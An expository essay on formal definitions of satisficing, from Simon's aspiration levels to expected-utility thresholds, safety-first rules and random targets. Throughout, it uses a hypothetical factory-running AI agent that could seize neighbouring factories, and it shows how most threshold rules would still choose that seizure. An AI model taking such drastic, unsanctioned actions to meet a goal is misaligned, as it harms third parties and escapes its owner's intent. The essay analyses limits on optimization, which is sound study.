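# Formal definitions of satisficing agents, and which of them limit optimization

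## What satisficing means and where a threshold can be placed

Satisficing is choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A house seller satisfices by setting a minimum price and taking the first offer above it. A chess player satisfices by playing a forced win without checking for another. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed this behaviour as a replacement for "economic man", the imaginary chooser of economic theory who surveys every alternative and picks the one that ranks highest. That paper uses neither of the idea's current names. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces the word "satisficing" to a follow-up article Simon published in 1956, and Competition Policy International dates his phrase "bounded rationality" to 1957.

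Decision theorists, economists and AI researchers have defined "good enough" precisely in different ways. Two agents that both aim for "at least 10" of something can behave very differently, depending on what has to reach 10. The same details determine whether an agent that only aims for enough would also avoid drastic measures.

### Four plans for a factory

Suppose the owner of a factory asks the artificial agent running it for at least 10 widgets. The agent has four plans. A small batch yields 9 widgets for certain. A normal batch yields 11 with probability 0.95. A gamble on an untested process yields 40 with probability 0.30. Seizing the neighbouring factories yields 1,000 with probability 0.999. Each of the last three plans yields nothing if it fails.

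Decision theorists call each of these plans a lottery, meaning an option that consists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. Here it is simply the number of widgets made, so 40 widgets count four times as much as 10. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its utilities, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula for a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

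EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

For the normal batch this comes to 0.95 × 11 + 0.05 × 0 = 10.45.

| Plan | Outcomes | Expected utility (mean number of widgets) | Chance of at least 10 | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 9 for certain | 9 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Normal batch | 11 with probability 0.95, else 0 | 10.45 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Gamble | 40 with probability 0.30, else 0 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.099 |
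| Seizure | 1,000 with probability 0.999, else 0 | 999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The last column is a reference distribution, which gives the probability that some ordinary or trusted process would choose each plan. A human manager, for instance, might run a normal batch six times in ten and seize the neighbours' property once in a thousand. These figures are specific to the example and don't follow from the idea of satisficing. They provide a baseline for measuring how far an agent departs from ordinary conduct. Some agents also use such a baseline to choose. Quantilizers, for example, rank the options by expected utility and sample from the top fraction of the reference distribution.

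A maximizer is an agent that chooses an option with the highest value of its objective, usually expected utility. In this factory, the maximizer seizes the neighbouring plants because that plan yields an expected 999 widgets, while the next best yields 12. It would still choose the seizure if it worked only two times in a hundred, since the average yield would be 20 widgets. The owner's figure of 10 doesn't affect the choice, because the utility function counts every widget, including those beyond the tenth.

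### Simon's proposal

Simon objected to how much work maximizing requires. To maximize expected utility, a person has to know the possible outcomes of each alternative, assign a value to every outcome, rank those values consistently and attach a probability to each outcome. Simon found no evidence that people do, or could do, these computations in any complex choice. He wanted a model of choice that fits the information and computing power people have.

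His main simplification was to replace fine-grained utility with a coarser scale, on which an outcome receives a 1 if it is satisfactory and a 0 if it is not. The boundary between the two is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, so both receive a 1.

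Simon himself raised the objection that any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000. He gave two replies. First, offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will bid $25,000. Second, the coarse scale may be a fair approximation to a finer one if additional money is worth very little to the seller once he has enough.

The reply about additional money does not apply to the factory. The agent there gains one unit of utility from each widget up to the thousandth, so a threshold at 10 ignores nearly all the utility it could gain. Any case for giving this agent a threshold has to rest on something other than approximation.

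The boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory can be somewhat blurred and still mark a definite aspiration level. Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, consider utility functions that stay within a distance ε of a sharp step from 0 to 1, and prove that the position of the step is unique whenever ε is below one half. If two positions both fitted, the function's values between them would have to be within ε of both 0 and 1, which is impossible when ε is below one half.

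Using the coarse scale, Simon's chooser first looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, then for an option whose possible outcomes all fall in that set. A chess player does this by picking out some clearly won positions and searching for a move that leads to one of them however the opponent replies. Simon roughly estimated that sixteen moves, eight from each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he tried the method on two middle-game positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

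The chooser examines options in sequence and takes the first satisfactory one. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options prove easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Simon called this "a vague principle" and left its exact form open. Used-car dealers appear to follow a version of this rule. Artinger and colleagues describe research on an online market where virtually all dealers start with a high price and lower it at fixed intervals, usually by a set margin, until the car sells. Dealers facing denser competition cut the price sooner.

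According to Artinger and colleagues, Simon showed in the 1956 article how an organism with very limited mental powers could survive by satisficing, provided that its strategy suited its surroundings. So in both papers the purpose is to get by on little knowledge and little computation. The factory example isolates a different purpose, restraint, because the agent already knows every figure in the table and could easily find the maximum. Artinger and colleagues conclude that when all the probabilities are available, as they are here, satisficing typically does worse than optimizing by the optimizer's own measure. They find it most useful where nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance or where the best option is too hard to compute. An agent that satisfices in the factory therefore gives up expected widgets, and the benefit, if there is one, is that it leaves the neighbours alone.

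### Outcomes, options and search

A threshold needs something to apply to. The published paper mostly treats outcomes as the things that are satisfactory or unsatisfactory, but an earlier draft shows that Simon had considered other possibilities. Writing for the RAND Corporation, Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set down three conditions that an option might have to meet. With k for the aspiration level, they are:

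- Every possible outcome of the option has a value of at least k.
- The expected value of the option is at least k.
- The probability that the value falls below k is no more than some small amount.

The 1955 article keeps only the condition on every outcome. In the factory example, the three conditions admit different plans. Suppose k is 10 and the condition on probability allows a one-in-ten chance of falling short. Requiring every outcome to reach 10 rules out all four plans, because the small batch is one widget short and each of the others might produce nothing. Requiring an expected value of at least 10 admits the normal batch, the gamble and the seizure. Limiting the chance of falling short admits only the normal batch and the seizure.

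These results depend on a distinction between judging outcomes and judging plans. An outcome threshold applies to what actually results, so 11 widgets might pass and 9 fail. This is enough to grade a day's production afterward, but choosing a plan that morning takes a further rule, because a plan with uncertain results passes in some cases and fails in others, and the agent has to weigh those cases. Simon's published rule requires a pass in every case. A more lenient agent might accept any plan with a high enough chance of passing, which is a probability threshold, or might look for the plan with the highest chance.

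An expected-utility threshold instead applies to the plan as a whole, using an average that may be a number of widgets the plan can never produce. The gamble has a 30% chance of yielding 40 widgets and a 70% chance of yielding none, so its expected utility is 12, which passes a threshold of 10 even though the owner usually gets nothing. Wanting 10 widgets delivered is therefore different from wanting an average of 10 over many days.

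The threshold can also determine when the search stops. An agent might consider plans one at a time and accept the first with an expected utility of at least 10. If it considers them in the order of the table, it rejects the small batch and accepts the normal batch, so it never reaches the seizure. In the reverse order, it accepts the seizure at once. The order alone determines what happens to the neighbours. For the man selling his house, the order depends on when buyers turn up. If he knew how likely each future offer was, he could calculate the best price to hold out for, as Simon showed in an appendix. But Simon conceded that no theory could predict which of several winning moves a chess player would think of first, and the same problem arises for any agent that thinks up its own plans.

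### Choosing among acceptable options, and what to do when there are none

The acceptable set contains the available options that meet the threshold. It often has several members, so the agent needs a selection rule to pick one. With a threshold of 10 on expected utility, the factory's acceptable set contains the normal batch, the gamble and the seizure. An agent that selects the option with the highest expected utility seizes the neighbouring factories, as the maximizer does. If it instead picks one of the three at random with equal chances, it seizes them one time in three. In Simon's procedure, "take the first one found" is both the stopping rule and the selection rule. This is convenient for an agent with little time, but the result depends on the order of search.

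The acceptable set in Simon's two-step procedure can also be empty, as it was when every outcome had to reach 10. In that case, Simon's chooser can either lower its aspiration level until an option qualifies, or keep the level and look for options it had not yet considered. He described a chooser that tends to look for new options as more persistent than one that tends to lower its level. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) counts both adjustments among the five parts of Simon's concept, along with sequential search, the aspiration level and the stopping rule.

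In the factory, the two remedies can lead to opposite plans. Suppose the agent has thought of only the small batch, the normal batch and the gamble, and requires a 0.99 chance of making at least 10 widgets. None of the three is reliable enough. An agent that lowers its threshold to 0.95 runs a normal batch. A persistent agent keeps the threshold at 0.99 and continues searching until it finds a drastic plan, the seizure, which it accepts because the chance of success is 0.999.

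Lowering the level has its own drawback. If every possible outcome must be satisfactory, no plan qualifies until the level drops from 10 widgets to 9. Then only the small batch qualifies, and it is certain to leave the owner short. A designer might prefer a third option, in which an agent with an empty acceptable set does nothing and reports back. Simon's paper does not discuss this option, perhaps because a person choosing a house or a chess move usually has nobody to report to.

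Simon expected a rising aspiration level to reduce the satisfactory options to nearly one. For a factory agent with a threshold on expected utility, the seizure is the only plan left once the level passes 12. Aspiration levels can also fail to settle. When Wall simulated organizations whose managers satisfice with both kinds of adjustment, aspiration levels swung up and down, at times below zero, and search became intense as the managers' decisions became more interdependent.

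## When a satisficer counts as a maximizer

Some economists and philosophers hold that satisficing is maximizing under another name, which can mean three things. The first is that some function takes its highest value on exactly the options the satisficer accepts. This is true of any satisficer with an acceptable option, so it doesn't distinguish one satisficer from another. The second is that the satisficer's preferences fit the expected-utility formula for some assignment of utilities to outcomes, which is true under some definitions of satisficing and false under others. The third is that the agent searches for the maximum of something when deciding what to do, and whether this is true depends on how the agent works inside.

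### The indicator function

Let S be the acceptable set. Its indicator function gives every available option x a score:

1_S(x) = 1 if x is in S, and 0 if it is not

If the set S of acceptable options has at least one member, the highest value of 1_S is 1, and the options with that value are exactly the members of S. Choosing an acceptable option is therefore the same as maximizing 1_S.

The proof doesn't depend on why the options in S are acceptable, so it would work just as well if the factory owner had picked them at random. It also doesn't determine which option in S the agent chooses. With a threshold of 10 on expected utility, the normal batch, the gamble and the seizure all score 1. An agent that always runs a normal batch maximizes this function, and so does an agent that always seizes the neighbouring factories. A finer function could give a 1 to the normal batch alone, but whoever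 wrote it would already have to know the agent's choice.

The equivalence fails when S is empty. Every option then scores 0, so every option is a maximizer and the instruction permits all of them, although none is acceptable.

An online forum post, *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer*, looks for a more informative translation. Its satisficer takes the first plan it finds whose expected utility exceeds a threshold. The post rules out the obvious candidate, capping the utility of each outcome at the threshold and maximizing the average. In the factory example, with a cap of 10, the normal batch has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and the seizure 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so the capped maximizer always seizes the neighbours' plants, while the satisficer might have stopped at the normal batch. A utility function that does work gives 1 to every possible world in which the agent acts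 as the satisficer would, and 0 to every other world. But nobody could write that function without first specifying everything the satisficer does, and the post dismisses it as uninteresting.

### Expected utility and the independence axiom

The claim about expected utility has more content. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit the formula. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, explains their theorem, which rests on conditions, or axioms, that an agent's preferences between lotteries might meet:

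- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: its ranking of A and B stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

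Stefánsson adds a condition that writers often leave unstated: two lotteries with the same final probabilities are equally good, however many stages they have. If an agent's preferences meet all these conditions, there is a utility function over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary. If the agent's preferences break any of the conditions, no such function exists.

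In symbols, independence means that for any lottery C and any probability p above zero, the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C. Suppose the factory agent prefers the normal batch to the gamble, and then learns of a one-in-two chance that a power cut will stop all production that day. If the power fails, both plans yield nothing. If it doesn't, the agent faces the same choice as before, so the news gives it no ground for switching. The expected-utility formula has this feature built in:

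EU(pA + (1 − p)C) = p EU(A) + (1 − p) EU(C)

The last term is the same whether the agent picks A or B, so it cancels out of the comparison.

People often violate independence, as the economist Maurice Allais showed. In Stefánsson's version, a person chooses between two sets of 34 tickets and draws one ticket from the chosen set. Every ticket in the first set pays £2,400, while in the second set 33 tickets pay £2,500 and one pays nothing. Many people choose the certain £2,400. But when 66 blank tickets are added to each set, leaving a 34% chance of £2,400 or a 33% chance of £2,500, many of the same people choose the second set, even though both sets changed in the same way.

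Some theorists defend these people by redescribing the outcomes. They argue that drawing the one losing ticket after turning down guaranteed money is worse than merely winning nothing, because it also brings disappointment. If that outcome is "£0 plus disappointment", the second choice no longer contains the first, and their choices no longer violate independence. Redescribing the outcome is reasonable in this case, but a theorist free to do so at will could defend almost any pattern of choice this way. The forum post's utility function relies on the same freedom, since it counts the agent's own actions as part of the outcome. The claim that a satisficer maximizes expected utility is therefore informative only after someone has specified the outcomes, which in the factory example are numbers of widgets.

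Once the outcomes are settled, independence is the axiom to check. A rule that only divides lotteries into acceptable and unacceptable ones produces a ranking with two grades. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies continuity trivially, because continuity concerns three lotteries each better than the next, and a two-grade ranking has no such three. A threshold on expected utility violates independence, because mixing two acceptable plans with the same poor one can leave one above the threshold and the other below it. An agent that ranks plans by their chance of yielding at least 10 widgets satisfies independence.

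All this treats the two grades as the agent's preferences. A satisficer might instead prefer an expected 12 widgets to an expected 10.45 and settle for 10.45 anyway. Its preferences could then meet every axiom even though it doesn't act on them, and an observer who saw only its choices might not be able to tell which preferences it had.

### Searching for a maximum

Neither of these claims implies that the agent looks for a maximum. Suppose the owner replaces the agent with a timer that starts a normal batch every morning without comparing any plans. The timer still maximizes the indicator function of the set whose only member is the normal batch. It also maximizes expected utility if making exactly 11 widgets has utility 1 and making any other number has utility 0, because the normal batch then has an expected utility of 0.95 and the other three plans have 0.

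Stefánsson writes that an agent whose preferences meet the theorem's axioms can be "represented as" maximizing expected utility, where the utilities are only a numerical description of those preferences. The theorem was never meant to establish what happens inside the agent. Many economists have accepted this because they wanted to predict choices. Critics reply that people also want to explain a choice, by saying that someone took an option because it had the highest expected utility. Whether an agent actually searches for the highest value matters to the factory's neighbours when a fifth plan becomes possible, because such an agent might find the plan, while the timer never will.

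Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, makes a similar point about people who search. Unlike a satisficer, a careful optimizer counts the cost of searching and stops when the expected gain from looking further is less than that cost. Suppose Simon's house seller has an offer of $16,000, and waiting another month gives him a one-in-ten chance of $5,000 more, an expected gain of $500. If waiting costs him $600, the optimizer accepts, and so does a satisficer with an aspiration level of $15,000. If it costs $100, the optimizer waits but the satisficer still accepts. Even when they agree, only the optimizer needs an estimate of future offers. Schmidtz concludes that neither rule reduces to the other, and that calling satisficing a subtle kind of optimizing credits people with calculations they often don't perform.

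### Settling for less as a means to something better

Someone who satisfices in this full sense might still have to justify it by appeal to a wider maximum. *Two Views of Satisficing* (Slote 2009) describes a common view that seeking less than the best is rational only in special circumstances, such as when maximizing is impossible or when settling in one area produces the best result overall. Slote's earlier book, *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), took a different view, on which a moderate person may turn down a snack that would do him good, or accept less than the top price for a house, because he doesn't need more. Slote also observed that people bent on getting the most out of every situation suffer anxieties that more casual people avoid.

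Schmidtz accepts the observation but thinks it counts only against optimizing one part of life at a time. Someone who wants better clothes to get a promotion, and the promotion to further a career, has good reason not to spend every weekend looking for the perfect suit. A person trying to make life as a whole go as well as possible will satisfice about most things. But when the options are already ranked and available, Schmidtz finds it hard to see the point of taking a lesser one. Metapsychology's review of *Satisficing and Maximizing* groups Michael Byron, James Dreier and Jan Narveson with Schmidtz.

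Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, illustrates the difficulty with two versions of a house sale. A seller can reasonably accept $150,000 even if holding out would probably bring more. But if a buyer writes down two offers, one of $150,000 and one of $160,000, it would be irrational to take the lower one, other things being equal. Being good enough can't be all that justifies accepting $150,000 in the first case, because it would then justify accepting it in the second. Only in the first case would the seller have to wait and worry to get more, and a maximizer can weigh waiting and worry against a higher price.

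The factory case resembles the sale with two written offers. The agent knows all four plans and values only widgets, so on this view it has no reason of its own to reject the seizure. The owner may have one, since an owner presumably cares about the neighbours, or at least about avoiding trouble with the police. Giving the agent a threshold would then serve the owner's wider goals.

### Whether the worse option needs a reason

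Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, argues that the two sides have partly talked past each other. He considers only agents who know all their options and how they rank, and distinguishes two ways they can choose less than the best. In "motivated submaximization", the agent wants as much of some good as it can get but gives up the best option because an independent consideration, such as another person's rights, counts against it. In radical satisficing, the agent wants only a certain amount, purely for its own sake, and takes a lesser option because it supplies that amount. Neither agent chooses the lesser option as a means to a wider optimum. Tucker thinks that most supposed defences of satisficing, including Slote's, defend something close to motivated submaximization. Slote's moderate person has a standing reason to take more, and his lack of need is a separate consideration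 against doing so.

Applying Tucker's distinction to the factory shows that respect for property protects the neighbours, even when the agent wants as many widgets as possible. Such an agent rejects the seizure and takes the gamble, which has the highest expected yield of the remaining options. An agent that wants only an expected 10 widgets, but has no such respect for property, can run a normal batch, but the seizure would also give it what it wants. Tucker himself points out that this agent can choose the best option without being incoherent.

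Radical satisficing also faces the objection that it is arbitrary. If nothing counts against the better option, there seems to be no reason to choose the worse one, and the philosopher Ben Bradley calls such a choice "completely gratuitous". Tucker finds two premises behind the most common form of the objection. He accepts the first, that an option's being better always gives an agent some reason to choose it, but rejects the second, that an agent with such a reason may choose a lesser option only if something independent counts against the better one.

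Tucker's reply depends on the difference between requiring a choice and justifying it. The pain of an operation requires a patient to refuse it unless something outweighs the pain, such as the need to save his life. The benefit of a snack justifies eating it, but a person who skips the snack has done nothing wrong. Tucker proposes that improvements both justify and require choosing the better option until an option is good enough. Beyond that point, they only justify it.

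Tucker also denies that there is no reason to choose the worse option. In a choice between a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being and one with 9,000,001, the 9,000,000 units are a very strong reason to choose the first life, although the second contains them too. Tucker compares this to a choice between giving 50 units of well-being to Joe and giving 50 to Jack, where the same reason supports either act and so permits passing over the other. The comparison shows that one reason can support both choosing an option and rejecting it when the options are equally good, but it is less clear that it can do so when one option is better.

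*Satisficing and optimality* (Byron 1998) raises a different charge, which Tucker also answers. Byron defines satisficing as choosing means that are merely good enough for one's end. If a person's end is the best life available, choosing 9,000,000 units over 9,000,001 defeats that end, and Tucker agrees that this is incoherent. His own satisficer avoids this incoherence because its end is to have at least 9,000,000 units.

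Tucker claims only a stalemate. He thinks the objections fail and that nobody has yet given a good argument on the other side. But his principle would allow a seller who is already well off to take $150,000 even with $160,000 written beside it. Anyone who shares Tenenbaum's judgment of that case has some evidence for the premise Tucker rejects.

Tenenbaum defends satisficing on other grounds. He imagines Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also likes to sing. At any moment she would rather sing than train, and one more second of singing makes no difference to her fitness. If she always acts on that preference, she never trains or runs the marathon, which she regards as unacceptable. There is also no greatest amount of singing compatible with the race, or none she could identify, because one more millisecond would never matter. Mary succeeds by doing enough of each. She needs a standard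 of "enough" because her aims are vague, no matter how much time and computing power she has.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem therefore does not apply to Mary, whether or not she satisfies independence, because her preferences are incomplete and, as Tenenbaum acknowledges, not transitive. Asking her about enough hypothetical choices could produce a complete ranking, but Tenenbaum doubts that her answers would reflect anything important about her. He grants that an agent with a complete preference ordering should maximize. The factory agent has such an ordering, since its utility function gives every plan a number, so his defence of satisficing does not cover it. An owner who wanted both a busy factory and good relations with the neighbours, with no fixed rate of exchange between them, would be closer to Mary's position.

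## Outcome thresholds and maximizing the probability of success

If the factory agent cares only whether it makes at least 10 widgets, it still has to choose among plans that might fail. One rule, probability-of-success maximization, is to choose the plan most likely to succeed. Like Simon's satisficer, an agent following this rule divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, but it doesn't simply take the first acceptable option.

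### A utility function with one step

Let t be the target and X the uncertain number of widgets that a plan yields. Give each outcome x the utility

u(x) = 1 if x ≥ t, and 0 if x < t

In the expected-utility formula, every outcome that reaches the target now contributes its probability, and every other outcome contributes nothing:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) = P(X ≥ t)

Maximizing the chance of success is therefore the same as maximizing expected utility with this function, including when plans tie. With a target of 10, the agent seizes the neighbouring factories, because that plan has the highest chance of success.

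Unlike the indicator function of an acceptable set, the step function can be defined using only the number 10, and it ranks plans that nobody has thought of yet.

Li and colleagues use a strict threshold, where only outcomes above x₀ receive a 1, so an outcome exactly on the target doesn't count. The expected utility is then 1 − F(x₀), where F(x₀) is the probability of an outcome no higher than x₀. If x₀ is 10, a plan certain to yield exactly 10 widgets would score 0, even though the owner asked for only 10.

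Under either version, how far an outcome falls short of the threshold doesn't affect its score, so the small batch, which is one widget short, scores no better than leaving the factory idle.

### Safety-first rules

The economist A. D. Roy proposed a similar rule for investors in 1952. The investor chooses a disaster level d, then holds the portfolio least likely to finish below it. The portfolio must fit within a budget and have an expected final wealth of at least d, as Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) explain in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*.

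An investor may not know the full distribution of returns, but may have estimates of their mean μ and standard deviation σ. Roy's solution was to use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It states that the probability of landing at least k away from the mean is no more than σ²/k². To finish at d or lower, the portfolio has to land at least μ − d below its mean. So if μ is greater than d,

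P(X ≤ d) ≤ P(|X − μ| ≥ μ − d) ≤ σ²/(μ − d)²

Minimizing this bound means maximizing (μ − d)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the disaster level. Jansen and colleagues (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, credit the bound with making Roy's criterion usable. When returns are normally distributed, maximizing this ratio also minimizes the actual probability of disaster, which then depends only on the ratio. Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, notes that for normal returns the criterion equals the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of investment performance that divides excess return by standard deviation.

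For other distributions the bound can be very loose. The normal batch has a mean of 10.45 widgets and a standard deviation of about 2.4, so when d is 10 widgets, the bound on its chance of failure is about 28. That is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1, and the true chance is 0.05. For the seizure, the bound is 0.00102, very close to the true chance of 0.001.

The ratio can also rank plans badly, because unusually high outcomes raise the standard deviation too. Suppose one plan yields 20 widgets with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise, while a second yields 20 with probability 0.95 and 1,000 otherwise. The second plan never misses the target and never yields less than the first, yet its ratio is 0.28 and the first plan's is 2.06. Pav adjusts Roy's criterion for distributions that are not normal, and reports that the adjusted objective is consistent with first-order stochastic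 dominance, meaning that it does not rank one option below another if the first is at least as likely to reach every level.

Two later rules use the same expected result, disaster level and chance of falling below it, but in different roles. Lester Telser (1955) fixed an acceptable chance of disaster, α, and maximized the expected return among portfolios whose chance of disaster was no more than α. Shinji Kataoka (1963) also fixed α, but maximized the level that the return would fall below with a probability of no more than α, which means maximizing a quantile of the return distribution.

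| Rule | Objective | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Roy | Minimize P(X < d) | E(X) ≥ d |
| Telser | Maximize E(X) | P(X < d) ≤ α |
| Kataoka | Maximize d | P(X < d) ≤ α |

In the factory example, all three rules choose the seizure when d is 10 and α is 0.01, though Kataoka's rule doesn't need d in advance. If the seizure is unavailable, their choices differ. Roy's rule selects the normal batch, which has the lowest chance of falling short among the remaining plans. Telser's selects nothing, because no remaining plan is 99% reliable. Kataoka's selects the small batch, because 9 widgets is the highest output that any remaining plan reaches with probability at least 0.99.

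Roy's rule is not quite the same as maximizing the chance of success, because it also constrains the mean. A plan that yields exactly 10 widgets with probability 0.99, and otherwise none, is more reliable than the normal batch, but Roy's rule excludes it because its mean is only 9.9.

Telser's constraint can also use Chebyshev's inequality. An investor who knows only μ and σ can guarantee that the chance of disaster is at most α by requiring σ²/(μ − d)² ≤ α, with μ above d. *Safety-First Rules under Chance-Constrained Linear Programming* uses this kind of inequality to try to define tolerance levels that depend relatively little on the shape of the distribution. However, this requirement can exclude good options. With α at 0.1, it would rule out the normal batch, which fails only one time in twenty.

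### Ordinary utility as a random target

An agent pursuing a target is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility function is a step function. Conversely, *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) shows that a very large class of expected-utility maximizers can be described as pursuing a target, if the target may be random.

If a utility function U is continuous, never decreases, and is not constant on a bounded range of outcomes, we can rescale it to run from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best, because its zero point and unit are arbitrary. The rescaled U has every property of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is no higher than a given value.

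So let T be a random target with exactly this distribution, so that P(T ≤ x) = U(x), and let T be independent of the lottery X. If the lottery yields xᵢ, the chance that xᵢ meets the target is U(xᵢ). Averaging over the outcomes gives

P(X ≥ T) = p₁P(T ≤ x₁) + … + pₙP(T ≤ xₙ) = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₙU(xₙ) = EU

This completes the proof. The first equality requires independence because the chance of meeting the target must depend only on the number xᵢ, not on which lottery produced it.

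For example, over the range from 0 to 1,000 widgets, the plain widget maximizer's rescaled utility for x widgets is x/1,000, which is the distribution function of a target equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The normal batch beats such a target with probability 0.95 × 0.011 = 0.01045, the gamble with probability 0.012 and the seizure with probability 0.999. Each probability is the option's expected number of widgets divided by 1,000. The widget maximizer therefore makes the same choices as an agent that wants to reach a single quota but considers every quota in that range equally likely.

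In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) extend the result to Leonard Savage's theory, in which the agent's probabilities come from its own preferences instead of being given in advance. They conclude that if an agent obeys Savage's axioms, nobody can tell from its preferences whether it is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. They recommend the language of targets partly because it is easier to teach. Most people understand what it means to be asked what they need to achieve, but few know what it means for one outcome to have twice the utility of another.

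They also point out that utilities were already probabilities. A standard way to measure the utility of an outcome x is to offer a person a choice between x for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The utility of x is the probability of the best outcome that makes the person indifferent. This procedure doesn't specify an event with that probability, but the random target supplies one, the event that x meets the target.

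Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target could represent the value of walking away from the decision, a threshold the agent knows only imperfectly, or what the agent regards as a fair result, though none of the three entirely convinces them. The second interpretation fits some practical cases. For example, the factory owner might have a customer who will order 8, 10 or 12 widgets, each with probability one third. The chance of filling the order is then 0.33 for the small batch, 0.63 for the normal batch, 0.30 for the gamble and 0.999 for the seizure. Uncertainty about the order raises the seizure's advantage over the normal batch from 0.049 to 0.366, because extra widgets help if the order turns out to be larger.

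Targets can also explain attitudes to risk. If low targets are the most likely, the first few widgets add more to the chance of success than later ones, so the utility function flattens as it rises and the agent is risk-averse. If the target is probably close to what a person already has, the function is S-shaped, so the person avoids risk when facing gains and seeks it when facing losses. Bordley and LiCalzi observe that this is the pattern in prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based on experiments.

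The equivalence has two limits. First, an unbounded utility function cannot be rescaled to have an upper bound of 1. Castagnoli and Li Calzi reply that any realistic set of prizes is bounded.

The second limit is that the threshold must be independent of the outcome. Suppose a customer orders 11 widgets on hot days and 9 on cold days, and half of all days are hot. One machine makes exactly the number ordered each day, while another makes 9 on hot days and 11 on cold days. The first machine always fills the order, and the second fills it half the time. Both machines give the same lottery over widgets, so they have the same expected utility under any utility function on widgets. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) therefore treats expected utility as a special case of ranking options by their probability of beating a benchmark.

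Bordley and LiCalzi consider people who raise their target when an outcome is good and lower it when the outcome is bad. If the target moves only part of the way towards the outcome, the ranking of plans doesn't change. Suppose the target starts at 10 and moves halfway. If the result is 40, the target rises to 25, which 40 still meets. If the result is 9, the target drops to 9.5, which 9 still misses.

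### Valuing success and quantity together

A factory owner might value every widget and also care especially about reaching 10. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility*, model this kind of preference by adding the overall chances of success and failure to expected utility. With a for the weight on success and b for the weight on failure, the value of a lottery is

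V = EU + a P(success) − b P(failure)

This too is an expected utility. The new utility function is u(x) + a for outcomes that succeed and u(x) − b for those that fail, so it follows the original curve but jumps at the aspiration level. If reaching the level exactly counts as success, the two probabilities add up to 1, and only the size of the jump, a + b, affects the agent's choices. Bakó and Neszveda (2024), in *An aspirational perspective on the negative risk-return relationship*, use a simpler version with one fixed penalty λ for falling short:

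V = EU − λ P(X < t)

In the factory example, this gives the normal batch a value of 10.45 − 0.05λ and the gamble a value of 12 − 0.7λ. If the agent can't seize the factories, it gambles when λ is below about 2.4 widgets and runs a normal batch when λ is higher. Mixing two objectives doesn't restrain an agent when the same drastic plan is best on both. If the agent can seize the factories, it does so at every λ ≥ 0, because that plan has both the highest expected output and the lowest chance of failure.

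The evidence that people have such a jump in their preferences is mixed. Researchers have often assumed that it lies at zero, the boundary between gains and losses. Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven, in *No aspiration to win*, tested this in two experiments, using lotteries of varying complexity, and found no support for a jump there. Bakó and Neszveda cite research on marathon runners, who tend to set themselves a finishing time and, if they miss it, care little by how much. The two findings are compatible, because a runner has chosen a time and trained for it, whereas an experimental subject offered a few lotteries may have no particular attachment to zero.

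### Targets and bold play

A target can make an agent take risks that it would otherwise refuse. *Attitudes Toward Success and Failure* (Alaoui and Penta, 2026) gives two examples. A student who is likely to fail takes a risky resit for a small chance of passing, and a salesperson gambles instead of settling for sales just below the bonus cutoff.

For example, a gambler might have 10 units and need 20. Each bet pays even money and he wins it with probability 0.4, so if he stakes all 10 units at once, he reaches 20 with probability 0.4.

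Suppose he instead stakes one unit at a time until he has either 20 units or none. Let h(i) be his chance of success when he holds i units. The next bet takes him up one unit with probability 0.4 or down one with probability 0.6, so

h(i) = 0.4 h(i + 1) + 0.6 h(i − 1)

which rearranges to

h(i + 1) − h(i) = 1.5 [h(i) − h(i − 1)]

Each additional unit therefore raises his chance of success by 1.5 times as much as the previous one did. The first ten units raise it from 0 to h(10), and the next ten raise it by 1.5¹⁰ times that amount. Since h(20) is 1, the two increases add up to 1:

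h(10) = 1/(1 + 1.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.017

Small bets are ruinous here because the gambler loses an average of 0.2 units for every unit he stakes. If he bets one unit at a time, he stakes about 48 units on average before he finishes, while the bold gambler stakes only 10.

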